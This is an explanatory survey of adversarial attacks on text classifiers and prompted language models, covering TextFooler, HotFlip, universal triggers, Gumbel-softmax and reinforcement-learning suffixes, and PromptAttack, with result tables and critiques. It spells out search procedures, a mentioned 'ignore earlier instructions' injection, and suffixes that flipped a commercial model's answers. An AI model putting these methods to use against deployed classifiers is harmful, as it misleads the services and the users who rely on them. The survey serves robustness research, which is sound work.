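DeepWordBug can score a word by replacing it with "unknown". For recurrent networks, which read a text in order, it can also compare predictions on parts of the sentence. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score of "favorite" is the prediction for "This is definitely my favorite" minus the prediction for "This is definitely my". The tail score is the prediction for "favorite restaurant" minus the prediction for "restaurant". The combined score adds the two, with an adjustable weight on the tail. The attack then misspells a fixed number of the top-scoring words.

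Across eight datasets, these edits reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words, and 48% for a convolutional network that processes characters. These 2018 results don't directly apply to BERT, which splits a word missing from its vocabulary into smaller pieces that are in it. A developer can also put a spell-checker in front of the classifier.

### The original results on BERT

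The table shows the 2020 results of two untargeted attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, against fine-tuned BERT models. MR contains single-sentence film reviews, similar to SST-2, and IMDb contains full-length ones. On the entailment datasets SNLI and MNLI, the attacks edited only the hypothesis, which is the sentence that may or may not follow from the premise.

| Dataset (average words in edited text) | Attack | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
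|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | TextFooler | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDb (215) | TextFooler | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDb (215) | BERT-Attack | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 |
| SNLI (8) | TextFooler | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| SNLI (8) | BERT-Attack | 89.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 16 |
| MNLI, matched (11) | TextFooler | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| MNLI, matched (11) | BERT-Attack | 85.1% | 7.9% | 8.8% | 19 |

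BERT-Attack needed fewer edits and queries than TextFooler on every dataset that both teams used, but it flipped fewer SNLI labels. Neither team tested on SST-2, CoLA, RTE or QQP, but later studies did.

Much of the effect comes from choosing the right words to edit. When Jin's team picked words at random and changed the same share of each text, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect on MNLI, where editing words in random order raised after-attack accuracy from 7.9% to 20.2%. Their random-order attack could make up for poor choices by editing more words, and the share of words changed rose from 8.8% to 12.2%.

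Jin and colleagues also noticed that, on a dataset of real and fake news articles, TextFooler could easily make a model label real news as fake, but the reverse was much harder. BERT's overall after-attack accuracy of 19.3% on that dataset is therefore a poor measure of how easily an attacker could make a fake story pass as real.

### Aiming the search at a chosen label

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label must change the search in three places. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* describes these changes for BU-SPO, an attack that replaces single words and two-word phrases.

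- **The stop condition.** The search stops only when the model gives the target label.
- **The word score.** The search ranks edits by how much they raise the target label's probability, not by how much they lower the correct label's.
- **The choice of replacements.** When the text contains the name of a person, place or organisation, the untargeted attack adds a common name of the same type from the other classes to the candidates. The targeted attack takes it from texts of the target class.

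Suppose a model gives a news item probabilities of 0.60 for business, 0.25 for world news, 0.10 for science and 0.05 for sports, and the target is sports. One edit changes these to 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. Another changes them to 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.25. The untargeted search takes the first edit, which makes world news the top class, and stops. The targeted search scores that edit zero because sports stays at 0.05, so it keeps the second edit, which raises sports by 0.20, and continues.

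On AG News, the paper tested BU-SPOF, a version that returns the successful text most similar to the original. The table gives its success rates for each target.

| Victim model | World | Sports | Business | Science/technology | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN reading words | 95.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| CNN reading characters | 66.0% | 66.2% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.5% |
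| LSTM reading words | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

The target made little difference for the two models that read words. For the character model, the success rate varied by 30 percentage points between targets, and the attack replaced an average of 9.1 words to reach "world" but 2.8 to reach "science/technology". Some targeted rates are higher than the untargeted rate for the same model. This can happen because the two searches follow different paths and use different names, so one can find an edit the other misses. They also may not have covered exactly the same texts. All three victim models are older designs without BERT's pretraining.

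These changes make almost no difference against a fine-tuned classifier on two-label tasks such as SST-2 and QQP, but all three could matter on MNLI. Replacing names is risky on sentence-pair tasks because changing the name in only one of two matching questions usually means they no longer match.

### Attacks that change a single word

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, examined the texts that existing attacks produced and found that many successes needed only one edit. On MR, one edit was enough for 49% of TextFooler's successes against BERT and 66% of those by CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model. The same words also recurred. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly made a model label business news as technology news.

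The team, based mainly at MIT, then measured the power of every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000. A word's flip capability, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts whose label changes when the word replaces some word in the text:

κ(w) = (correctly classified texts that w can flip from at least one position) / (all correctly classified texts)

The model's robustness, ρ, is 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary. Trying every word in every position of the MR texts took 115 hours on a graphics processor and gave a ρ of 83.8%, so the average word could flip 16.2% of the reviews. The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 30 of them, could flip as many as 49.4%. That figure is a share of reviews, although Chandler (2025) wrote in MIT's account of the study, *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, that such words could account for almost half of all label reversals.

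These measures count every flip, even one caused by replacing "good" with "awful". The team's attack, SP-Attack, is stricter. It tries each of the 50 words with the highest κ in every position, collects up to 50 versions that flip the label, and returns the one that scores best on similarity and fluency. The attack counts as successful only if the similarity score is above 0.8. With one changed word, SP-Attack succeeded on 93.5% of MR reviews and 82.1% of SST-2 inputs against BERT. The SST-2 model was weak, however, with a clean accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 92.4% for the BERT model in the *DA³* experiments.

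SP-Attack also needs more access to the model than TextFooler does, because it uses the model's gradients to estimate which words are powerful instead of testing every word. Anyone with the resulting list of words can then attack through ordinary queries, and Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could leak it. Retraining BERT on single-word edits lowered the attack's success rate on SST-2 to 68.8%. The study appeared in the journal *Expert Systems* in July 2025.

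### Preparing the edits in advance

Scoring every word of a long text takes many queries. A 215-word review needs about 215 before the attack tries its first replacement. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, combine earlier selection methods to reduce the number of queries. Other researchers do much of the work before they see the text.

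Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of effective substitutions for IMDb reviews. For each of the 200 most frequent content words, they ran a modified TextFooler on 100 reviews containing it and recorded which replacements flipped the label. A substitution scores higher if it lowers the model's confidence more, has a larger estimated influence on the model's answer, or has succeeded more often. It scores lower the more it distorts the meaning.

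Each direction has its own dictionary. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" helps turn a positive label negative, but the reverse replacement does not work equally well for turning a negative label positive. The team reversed all the substitutions that turned positive labels negative, and the resulting list overlapped by only about 5% with the list that turned negative labels positive. A seller trying to disguise bad reviews would therefore need a different list from a competitor trying to discredit good ones. The published success rate combines the two directions.

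To attack a review, the program queries the model for its label, picks the matching dictionary and applies the highest-scoring substitutions, up to 30. Once the label flips, the program undoes any unnecessary edits. Against BERT, the attack succeeded on 99.70% of reviews with an average of 27.49 queries and changed 5.35% of the words. TextFooler used 106.73 queries in the same experiment.

The query count leaves out building the dictionary and 2,000 practice attacks on reviews from the test set. The team used these attacks to adjust the scores. Without them, the attack needed 29.11 queries and succeeded 98.51% of the time, so practice explains little of the saving. A dictionary built on a similar model worked nearly as well, with 99.29% success after the practice attacks. The victim model was trained on only 1,000 reviews, and the results are for long texts, not short ones like SST-2's.

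Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained the part of the attack that proposes words. They used reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely when they earn a reward. During training, a BERT-based attacker replaces words at random positions in an entailment pair, and its reward for an edited text x′ is

r = α × [C(y | x) − C(y | x′)] + (1 − α) × similarity(x, x′)

C(y | x) is the victim model's confidence in the correct label. In the entailment experiments, α was 1, so the attacker received no reward for preserving meaning. At attack time, the attacker ranks the words by deleting or masking them, then tries up to 40 proposals for each of the top three until the victim predicts any wrong label.

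| Dataset | Proposer | After-attack accuracy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | trained | 2.03% | 13 |
| SNLI | untrained | 5.73% | 18 |
| MNLI, matched | trained | 0.90% | 15 |
| MNLI, matched | untrained | 3.00% | 14 |
| MNLI, mismatched | trained | 0.80% | 16 |
| MNLI, mismatched | untrained | 2.10% | 32 |

The attack edited only the hypothesis and cut BERT's accuracy to about 2% or less, using fewer than 20 queries on average. An untrained BERT proposer did nearly as well, so most of the drop comes from the search and its loose rules rather than from learning the victim's weaknesses. The attack has no grammar check, and in one example it replaced a full stop with the letter "g", turning "people." into "peopleg". The model's answer changed from entailment with 92% confidence to neutral with 58%. On RTE, which merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, the same change would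 flip the answer to the opposite label.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack changed 5.1% of the text on SNLI, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. The average SNLI hypothesis has eight words, so a single edit changes about 12% of it. The 5.1% is therefore probably a share of the premise and hypothesis together, and the two figures are not comparable.

### Short texts, strict checks and missing probabilities

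Attacks can easily change a classifier's label for a short text, but good edits are harder to find. BERT-Attack reduced accuracy on SNLI to 7.4% by editing the hypothesis and only to 16.1% by editing the premise, which averages 18 words. But the edited hypotheses had an average similarity score of 0.40, against 0.55 for the premises. Li and colleagues argue that words predicted from context are less suitable replacements when there is very little context, and suggest adding synonyms for such inputs. Similarity scores are also a weaker check on short texts, as Jin's team found that they became more stable only above about ten words.

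Requiring the altered text to be more similar to the original removes many successes. TextFooler's original results correspond to a success rate of about 87% against BERT on both MR and AG News, with average similarity scores of 0.65 and 0.57. When Xu and colleagues ran it and required a score above 0.8, it succeeded on 72.4% of MR texts and 65.2% of AG News texts. They trained their own BERT models, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Gniewkowski and colleagues required 95% similarity and changed the predicted label of only 2.3% of AG News articles by substituting synonyms, although they also used a different search method.

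*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) found that edits made by TextFooler and an earlier genetic search often broke the rules they were supposed to follow. It introduced a stricter variant, TFAdjusted, whose edits people judged to preserve meaning and grammar. The text of the TextFooler paper describes comparing each edited sentence with the original, but its pseudocode compares it with the previous edited version, which would let small shifts in meaning add up.

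The word-scoring step fails when the model returns only a label. Deleting "wonderful" from the example review lowers the confidence from 0.93 to 0.58, but the attacker would see "positive" both times. Label-only attacks usually first replace several words at random until the label flips, then search for a version closer to the original that keeps the wrong label. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, four such attacks reduced BERT's accuracy to 1.3% on SNLI and 2.9% on matched MNLI, but with 1,000 queries per text. Enhos and colleagues point out that this many queries from one account can alert the service's owner.

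An attacker who cannot query the model has to rely on transfer, which means using texts built to fool a different model. This works much less well on long reviews than on entailment pairs. An LSTM still correctly labelled 85.1% of the IMDb reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, while ESIM, an older entailment model, correctly labelled 54.6% of the altered SNLI pairs.

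## Gradient search and fixed strings that flip many inputs

TextFooler and similar attacks query the model to test each candidate word. An attacker who has the model's weights can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement in a single calculation. By averaging these estimates over many texts, the attacker can also find a universal trigger, a fixed string that flips the model's prediction on many inputs.

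### The HotFlip estimate

Most of these attacks build on a step that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, derived for swapping one token for another. A model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The model's loss J on a text is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so a higher loss means a worse answer. The gradient g holds the slope of the loss for each number in the embedding at one position. Replacing token a with token b moves that embedding from e_a to e_b. If the slope stayed the same along the way, the loss would change by

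J(with b) − J(with a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The estimate is called first-order because it uses only the slope and ignores curvature.

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token's is (0.2, 0.5) and the gradient is (1.0, −2.0). These figures are invented.

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from current token | Estimated change in loss |
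|---|---|---|---|
| first | (0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| second | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.1) | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| third | (0.1, 0.7) | (−0.1, 0.2) | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 |

If the loss was 0.1, the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.90. The first candidate should raise the loss to 1.3, which would lower that probability to 0.27. If there are only two labels, the model would then choose the wrong one.

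A text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 600,000 single swaps, and testing them directly would take one run of the model for each. HotFlip estimates the effects of all of them with one forward run for the loss and one backward run for the gradients. But the slope can change a lot between two embeddings, so later attacks usually use the estimates to pick a shortlist and then test those tokens on the model. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong label and looks for the token that lowers it most.

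Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly swapped characters. On AG News, changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto changed the model's label from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. The attack succeeded on 98% of the articles. Swapping whole words worked far less often. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the team allowed one or two swaps, only between words with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. Gradients speed up the search for such swaps, but they don't help when a word has few good synonyms. Only 41 sentences flipped, 2% of those the model had labelled correctly.

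### One trigger for a whole batch

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, turned HotFlip into a search for a single string. For a target label, they looked for the trigger that gives the lowest average loss for that label when it is added to every text in a dataset. Since the same swap happens in every text, the average of the estimates needs only the average gradient:

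average of (e_b − e_a) · g_i = (e_b − e_a) · (average of g_i)

Here g_i is the gradient for text i. The search then works as follows:

1. Fill the trigger with a neutral word, such as "the the the".
2. Put it in front of a batch of texts that share a correct label, and compute the average gradient of the target label's loss.
3. For each position in the trigger, rank the whole vocabulary by the estimate and keep the best few dozen words.
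4. Test those words on the batch, and keep the one with the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

A universal attack averages the change in loss over many inputs, so it can choose a different word than a per-input attack would. Suppose one word would change the target label's loss by −0.9, +0.3 and +0.3 on three reviews, and another by −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. A per-input attack on the first review would choose the first word, but a universal attack would choose the second, because it lowers the loss by an average of 0.3 rather than 0.1.

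For sentiment, the team attacked an LSTM trained on the two-class treebank. They used a word list to ban sentiment words from the triggers, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be a trivial attack. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. The triggers therefore flipped at least 66% and 73% of the reviews the model had classified correctly, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. Longer triggers worked better from positive to negative, where one word left accuracy at 46% and ten words left it at 13%.

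For entailment, the team used SNLI and added a single word to the start of the hypothesis. The table shows the predictions of one of the attacked models, an early entailment model called Decomposable Attention. In the paper's own table, the entailment and neutral columns seem to be swapped for neutral pairs, judging by the accuracies the paper gives elsewhere. The figures here correct that.

| Correct label | Added word | Model says entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
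|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | none | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| entailment | "nobody" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| entailment | "championship" | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |
| neutral | none | 11.7% | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| neutral | "nobody" | 0.0% | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| contradiction | none | 5.1% | 10.1% | 84.8% |
| contradiction | "impress" | 0.2% | 36.0% | 63.8% |

An attacker could move entailment pairs to either wrong label almost every time, using a different trigger word for each label. Contradictions were much harder to move. None of the listed words moved either of the other classes towards entailment, and "impress" made entailment predictions rarer. On RTE, a trigger of this kind would probably work well for changing "entailment" to "not entailment" but poorly for the reverse. Many of the trigger words are strongly associated with the target label in SNLI's training data.

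The words also transferred to another model. Wallace and colleagues chose them using two models and tested them on a third, whose average accuracy on entailment pairs fell from 90.9% to below 1%.

All of these models are older designs, and universal triggers worked less well on models that used BERT. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), repeated the attack on SST-2 with "negative" as the target. It succeeded on 100% of texts against a convolutional network that used no pretrained embeddings. When the classifiers took their input from a frozen copy of BERT, the success rate fell to between 16% and 43%, depending on the type of network. On AG News, with "business" as the target, the rate with BERT was at most 4%.

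That team also found triggers from a single example text, adding random noise to its embeddings to get a steadier gradient. On SST-2, 76% of the trigger words matched those the ordinary search found from batches of data. An attacker with the model's weights may therefore need almost no data from the task.

### Making the choice of a token differentiable

HotFlip makes a series of separate choices, each based on an estimate that may be poor. Another method replaces the choice with adjustable probabilities, which ordinary gradient descent can improve gradually.

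Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) call this method GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. The attack keeps a score Θ_ij for every position i in the text and every token j in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores for each position into probabilities. The attacker wants texts sampled from these probabilities to fool the model, but sampling blocks the gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the sampled token unchanged.

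The Gumbel-softmax relaxation gets round this. The attack adds random noise g_ij, drawn from a distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and computes

π_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij) / T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv) / T)

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The token with the highest noisy score is an exact random sample from the original probabilities. The formula gives a smooth version of that sample, and the temperature T controls how smooth it is. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The noisy scores are then 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3. At T = 1 the weights are 0.41, 0.55 and 0.04, and at T = 0.1 they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost zero.

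The model then receives a weighted sum of token embeddings instead of the embedding of one token. No real text corresponds to this sum, but every step from the scores to the loss is smooth, so the attack can use the gradient to adjust all the scores at once. At the end, the attack samples real tokens and checks whether they flip the label.

GBDA minimizes a sum of three terms. The first falls to zero once a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by a set margin. The second measures how improbable the text is under a language model, and the third measures how far its meaning is from the original's, using BERTScore, which compares tokens in context. TextFooler rejects any candidate that fails its similarity check, whereas GBDA can accept a slightly less similar text if it has a larger effect on the label.

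GBDA is a per-input attack. The table gives its results on matched MNLI for edits to the hypothesis. The victim was a fine-tuned BERT with a clean accuracy of 84.6%.

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Queries to BERT | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, white-box | 7.1% | not reported | 0.87 |
| GBDA, prepared on GPT-2 | 2.3% | 37 | 0.75 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 19 | 0.55 |
| TextFooler | 9.6% | 78 | 0.57 |

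In the second row, Guo and colleagues optimized the scores on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and then tried up to 1,000 sampled texts on BERT until one flipped the label. This attack needs only BERT's label, not its probabilities. It did better than the white-box version, probably because that version drew at most 100 samples and stayed closer to the original. It also did much better on long reviews than TextFooler's transfer tests, leaving BERT with 8.5% accuracy on IMDb, but it could try many texts on BERT, while TextFooler's tests gave the second model one finished text.

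A high similarity score did not always mean that the correct label stayed the same. In one MNLI example, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value" in a hypothesis about pesticide limits. The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which may well be the correct label for the new sentence.

### Short suffixes against three small models

Two papers from 2025 apply universal attacks to prompted language models, which answer through label words. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025) trained suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens and placed each one between the prompt and the words "The answer is:". The same suffix had to work on SST-2, RTE, MRPC and two question-answering datasets, BoolQ and PIQA. The victim models were Qwen2-1.5B, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B, each with one to two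 billion parameters.

The attack uses Gumbel-softmax to train a table of scores for the suffix tokens only, on a mixture of the five tasks. It bans label words, such as "yes", so that the suffix cannot contain an answer. Extra terms in the loss reward variety early in the search and penalize improbable strings, but the suffixes are still nonsense, such as the four-token "dash OleDb dangling haste". The attack is untargeted, because it lowers the probability of whatever label is correct.

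A companion paper, *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025), uses the same models and tasks but does not compute gradients through the victim model. The attack keeps a separate probability distribution over tokens for each position, samples suffixes and measures how much each one raises the loss on the correct label. It then uses proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to make suffixes that do better than a running average more likely.

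The table gives zero-shot results (the prompt contains no solved examples) for suffixes trained on Qwen2. Each group of three numbers shows the changes, in percentage points, for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens.

| Victim and task | Gumbel-softmax: clean accuracy | Change | Reinforcement learning: clean accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, SST-2 | 91% | −17, −16, −12 | 89% | −14, −9, −21 |
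| Qwen2, RTE | 83% | −5, −1, −2 | 83% | −22, −21, −24 |
| Qwen2, MRPC | 77% | −28, −15, −24 | 74% | −46, −50, −43 |
| Phi-1.5, SST-2 | 71% | −29, −29, −29 | 70% | −31, −31, −34 |
| Phi-1.5, RTE | 57% | −14, −14, −14 | 52% | −15, −15, −15 |
| Phi-1.5, MRPC | 73% | −45, −45, −45 | 70% | −46, −46, −46 |
| TinyLlama, SST-2 | 45% | −2, −2, −2 | 50% | −13, −13, −24 |
| TinyLlama, RTE | 57% | −9, −9, 0 | 53% | −7, −12, −10 |
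| TinyLlama, MRPC | 73% | −41, −35, −33 | 70% | −13, −42, −39 |

Qwen2 on SST-2 and RTE gives the clearest evidence, because it could do both tasks before the attack. Suffixes found by reinforcement learning lowered its RTE score by 21 to 24 points, while those found by Gumbel-softmax lowered it by at most 5. Longer suffixes did not reliably do more damage. Transfer between models is harder to judge, because Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama were close to chance on RTE and scored about the same on MRPC as a constant answer would. In the reinforcement-learning paper, suffixes trained on Phi-1.5 lowered Qwen2's RTE score by only 3 to 5 points, compared with 21 to 24 for suffixes trained on Qwen2 itself.

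Both papers report that their own suffixes beat Wallace's trigger search on most tasks, but they report very different results for that search. With four tokens against Qwen2, it lowers scores by 3 points on MRPC and 1 on RTE in the Gumbel-softmax paper, and by 21 and 15 in the reinforcement-learning paper. The older method's result therefore depends heavily on how the team ran it. The comparison also required one string to work across five tasks, while each of Wallace's own triggers targeted one class of one task.

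Soor and colleagues ran a further test with four solved examples in the prompt. They report that Qwen2's accuracy on SST-2 fell by up to 30 points, but their table lists identical accuracy changes for SST-2 and BoolQ at all three lengths, for both Qwen2 and TinyLlama. A copying error seems likely, so the SST-2 figures are hard to trust. The suffixes did not change Phi-1.5's accuracy on MRPC in this test, and Soor and colleagues call the task resistant. But Phi-1.5's clean accuracy was 69%, about what a model would get by always answering "equivalent", so its answers may not have depended on the text.

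### What calibration leaves uncorrected

Language models often give one label word a higher probability regardless of the input, and both papers correct for this with calibration. They compare a label word's probability after the full prompt with its probability after "The answer is:" alone. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.30 after the short prompt and 0.36 after the full one, while "no" rises from 0.05 to 0.12. "Yes" is still more probable, but its probability has grown by a factor of only 1.2, compared with 2.4 for "no", so "no" has the higher calibrated score.

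For a label with a single spelling, the calibrated loss is

−log P(label word | text, suffix, "The answer is:") + log P(label word | "The answer is:")

The second term does not contain the suffix, so it is the same for every suffix and cannot affect which one the search prefers. When a label has several spellings, such as "yes" and "Yes", calibration changes the weight of each spelling but does not measure any bias that the suffix adds. A suffix that pushes every answer towards "no" can therefore get a high score, especially when most correct answers are "yes". The team could have measured that bias by including the suffix in the short prompt.

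Accuracy does not correct for it either, because *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* picks the predicted label by comparing uncalibrated probabilities. The Gumbel-softmax paper reports the average calibrated log-probability of the correct label, which should fall under a successful attack. On Qwen2 it rose in eight of the nine zero-shot tests on SST-2, RTE and MRPC, even though accuracy fell in all nine. The paper first says that a fall marks a stronger attack and later says that a rise does. If its definition is right, the suffixes often raised the probability of the correct label but raised that of the wrong label more.

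### Signs that a suffix forces one label

If a model switches from always predicting the more common label to always predicting the other, its accuracy falls from p to 1 − p, where p is the share of examples with the more common label. This could explain some of the largest accuracy drops in both papers.

The zero-shot accuracy changes in the Gumbel-softmax paper are all multiples of 1/128, so the team probably tested 128 examples per task. On MRPC, Phi-1.5's accuracy of 73% would mean 93 correct answers. Suffixes of every length reduced that number by 58, to 35, and 93 + 35 = 128. These counts would result if 93 pairs were equivalent and the model answered "equivalent" to everything before the attack and "not equivalent" to everything after it. RTE fits the same pattern, with 73 correct answers before and 55 after, which also add up to 128. The full validation sets are 68.4% equivalent on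 MRPC and 52.7% entailment on RTE, so samples with 93 and 73 examples of the larger class would not be unusual.

The suffixes at all three lengths also removed exactly the same number of correct answers, which would be unlikely if their effect depended on the content of each text.

In the reinforcement-learning paper, MRPC accuracy falls by 0.46 in 13 of the 27 combinations of training model, victim model and suffix length. A complete switch from one constant answer to the other would cause that fall if the share of equivalent pairs, p, were 0.73. That share matches the sample in the Gumbel-softmax paper but not the clean accuracy of 0.70 that the reinforcement-learning paper reports for Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. If p were 0.70, a switch would lower accuracy by only 0.40, and on the full validation set it would lower it by 0.37. Taken at face value, a fall from 0.70 to 0.24 leaves accuracy below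 what either constant answer could produce.

One possible explanation is that the team measured clean and attacked accuracy on different samples. The earlier paper's clean accuracies fit better. A fall of 0.46 from 0.73 ends at 0.27, the share of non-equivalent pairs in that sample. Qwen2's largest fall, 0.50 from 0.77, also ends at 0.27. The most likely explanation for the repeated 0.46 is therefore that the attack forced the models to answer "not equivalent", but the published figures can't confirm this without a count of how often each model gave each label.

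A forced label does not explain all the results. Qwen2 stayed well above chance on SST-2 under both attacks. TinyLlama fell from 50% to 26% on SST-2, but giving the same answer every time would score about half, so the fall would require many reversed answers or another mismatch between samples. The reinforcement-learning table may also contain a labelling error. For suffixes trained on TinyLlama, the TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 results appear swapped when compared with each model's results elsewhere in the table.

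A suffix that forces "not equivalent" on every pair says little about how well the model compares sentences.

### Triggers made of more natural words

A string such as "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy for a reader or a filter to spot. Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tried to make triggers more fluent by minimizing

loss = attack loss + α × fluency loss

The fluency loss falls as each trigger token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. A larger α gives more natural triggers but usually makes the attack somewhat less effective. The search uses no data from the classification task. It hides a word in ordinary text and looks for a trigger that stops the pretrained model from predicting that word. The attacker then places the trigger between a review and a template such as "It was [mask].", where the model chooses between the label words "good" and "bad".

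The attacked model was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 16 examples per class for SST-2. With the best settings, five-token triggers changed nearly 100% of its correct answers. If the test set had SST-2's usual, roughly equal split of labels, these triggers must have flipped answers both from positive to negative and from negative to positive, because a string that forced one label could change only about half of the correct answers.

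Triggers found on RoBERTa also worked on other models, though less well. Against BERT-large, five-token triggers flipped between 36% and 60% of correct SST-2 answers. The fluency term did not reliably help transfer, since the version without it did worst with five tokens but best with three, at 64%. On OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which the team could only query, triggers flipped 24% of correct SST-2 answers. The model's accuracy without triggers was 92%.

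Typical triggers read like pieces of a web page, such as "Loading Results View". ChatGPT judged reviews with LinkPrompt triggers more natural than reviews with the older ones in about 90% of SST-2 comparisons. Xu and Wang concede that people still found the LinkPrompt triggers unnatural. Because the same trigger has to work with every review, it can't be written to follow on from the text of a particular review.

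Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added grammatical constraints to Wallace's search. They allowed only three-word patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun, and used GPT-2 to penalize improbable phrases. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, their triggers cut accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative reviews.

These rates look better than those of 2019, but the new triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". Wallace's team had banned sentiment words to prevent this. A reader might reasonably call a glowing review negative if it opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Even "bad bad bad", which the team wrote by hand, cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%. The paper appeared in May 2026 but cites no work later than 2021, so it is weak evidence about current models.

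Its appendix also shows why accuracy alone cannot establish that a targeted attack worked. On SNLI, the team reports that the word "mars" cut accuracy on neutral pairs from 88% to 1% in a test labelled "neutral to entailment". The same word cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.1% in a test labelled "entailment to contradiction". Because "mars" drives the model so strongly away from "entailment", it probably made the model label the neutral pairs as contradictions too. When the team tried to make the model label contradictions as entailments, accuracy fell only from 80% to 66%, much as in Wallace's experiments.

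### A fixed suffix against a 2026 decision model

Universal suffixes also work on at least one recent commercial classifier. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each answer to a developer's question and writes no text. The team first inserted common commands, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions and give the wrong answer, but these changed no correct answers in 10,240 paired tests.

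Suffixes found by search did much better. The team found one suffix for each of nine document-classification datasets, on subjects such as news, patents and court decisions, and added it to documents that the search had not used. The suffixes changed a correct "yes" to "no" for 114 of 264 documents (43%), with rates from 10% to 67% across datasets. A neutral note of the same kind flipped none.

These success rates cover one direction and count only documents that Jev had answered correctly and confidently, so Jev, unlike the near-chance models in the suffix papers, could do the task before the attack. Liu and colleagues also excluded words that name the subject of the question from the suffixes, so a news report about sport was still about sport after the change. They reported the results to TypeSafe before publishing them.

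## Attacks on prompted models: rewritten text, instructions and examples

A prompted classifier receives an instruction, sometimes a few labeled examples, and the text to classify. For sentiment, the instruction might be to answer "positive" or "negative", and an example might be a short review followed by its label. The model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so a change to any part can change the label. Outsiders usually control only the text to be classified. An attacker can alter the instruction or examples only by gaining access to the developer's prompt or by supplying material that the developer copies into it.

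### A model that rewrites text to fool itself

TextFooler and similar attacks test replacement words one at a time. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, instead asked the victim model to write the altered text. Their attack, PromptAttack, works as follows:

1. Give the model the original text and its correct label.
2. Tell it to write a version that keeps the meaning but should get a different label.
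3. Add one of nine editing instructions. Three concern characters (misspell up to two words, change up to two letters, or add up to two stray characters at the end). Three concern words (swap in synonyms, delete unimportant words, or add neutral ones). Three concern the sentence (add a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3", paraphrase, or change the syntax).
4. Reject the result if its meaning has moved too far. Character and word edits may change at most 15% of the words, and the BERTScore similarity to the original must reach a threshold of 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the task.
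5. Repeat with all nine instructions, ask the model to classify each version, and return the successful one that is most similar to the original.

In one successful attack on GPT-3.5, the model added "simply" to "this just felt like it did", and its label for the review changed from negative to positive. In another, adding only the emoticon ":)" changed the label.

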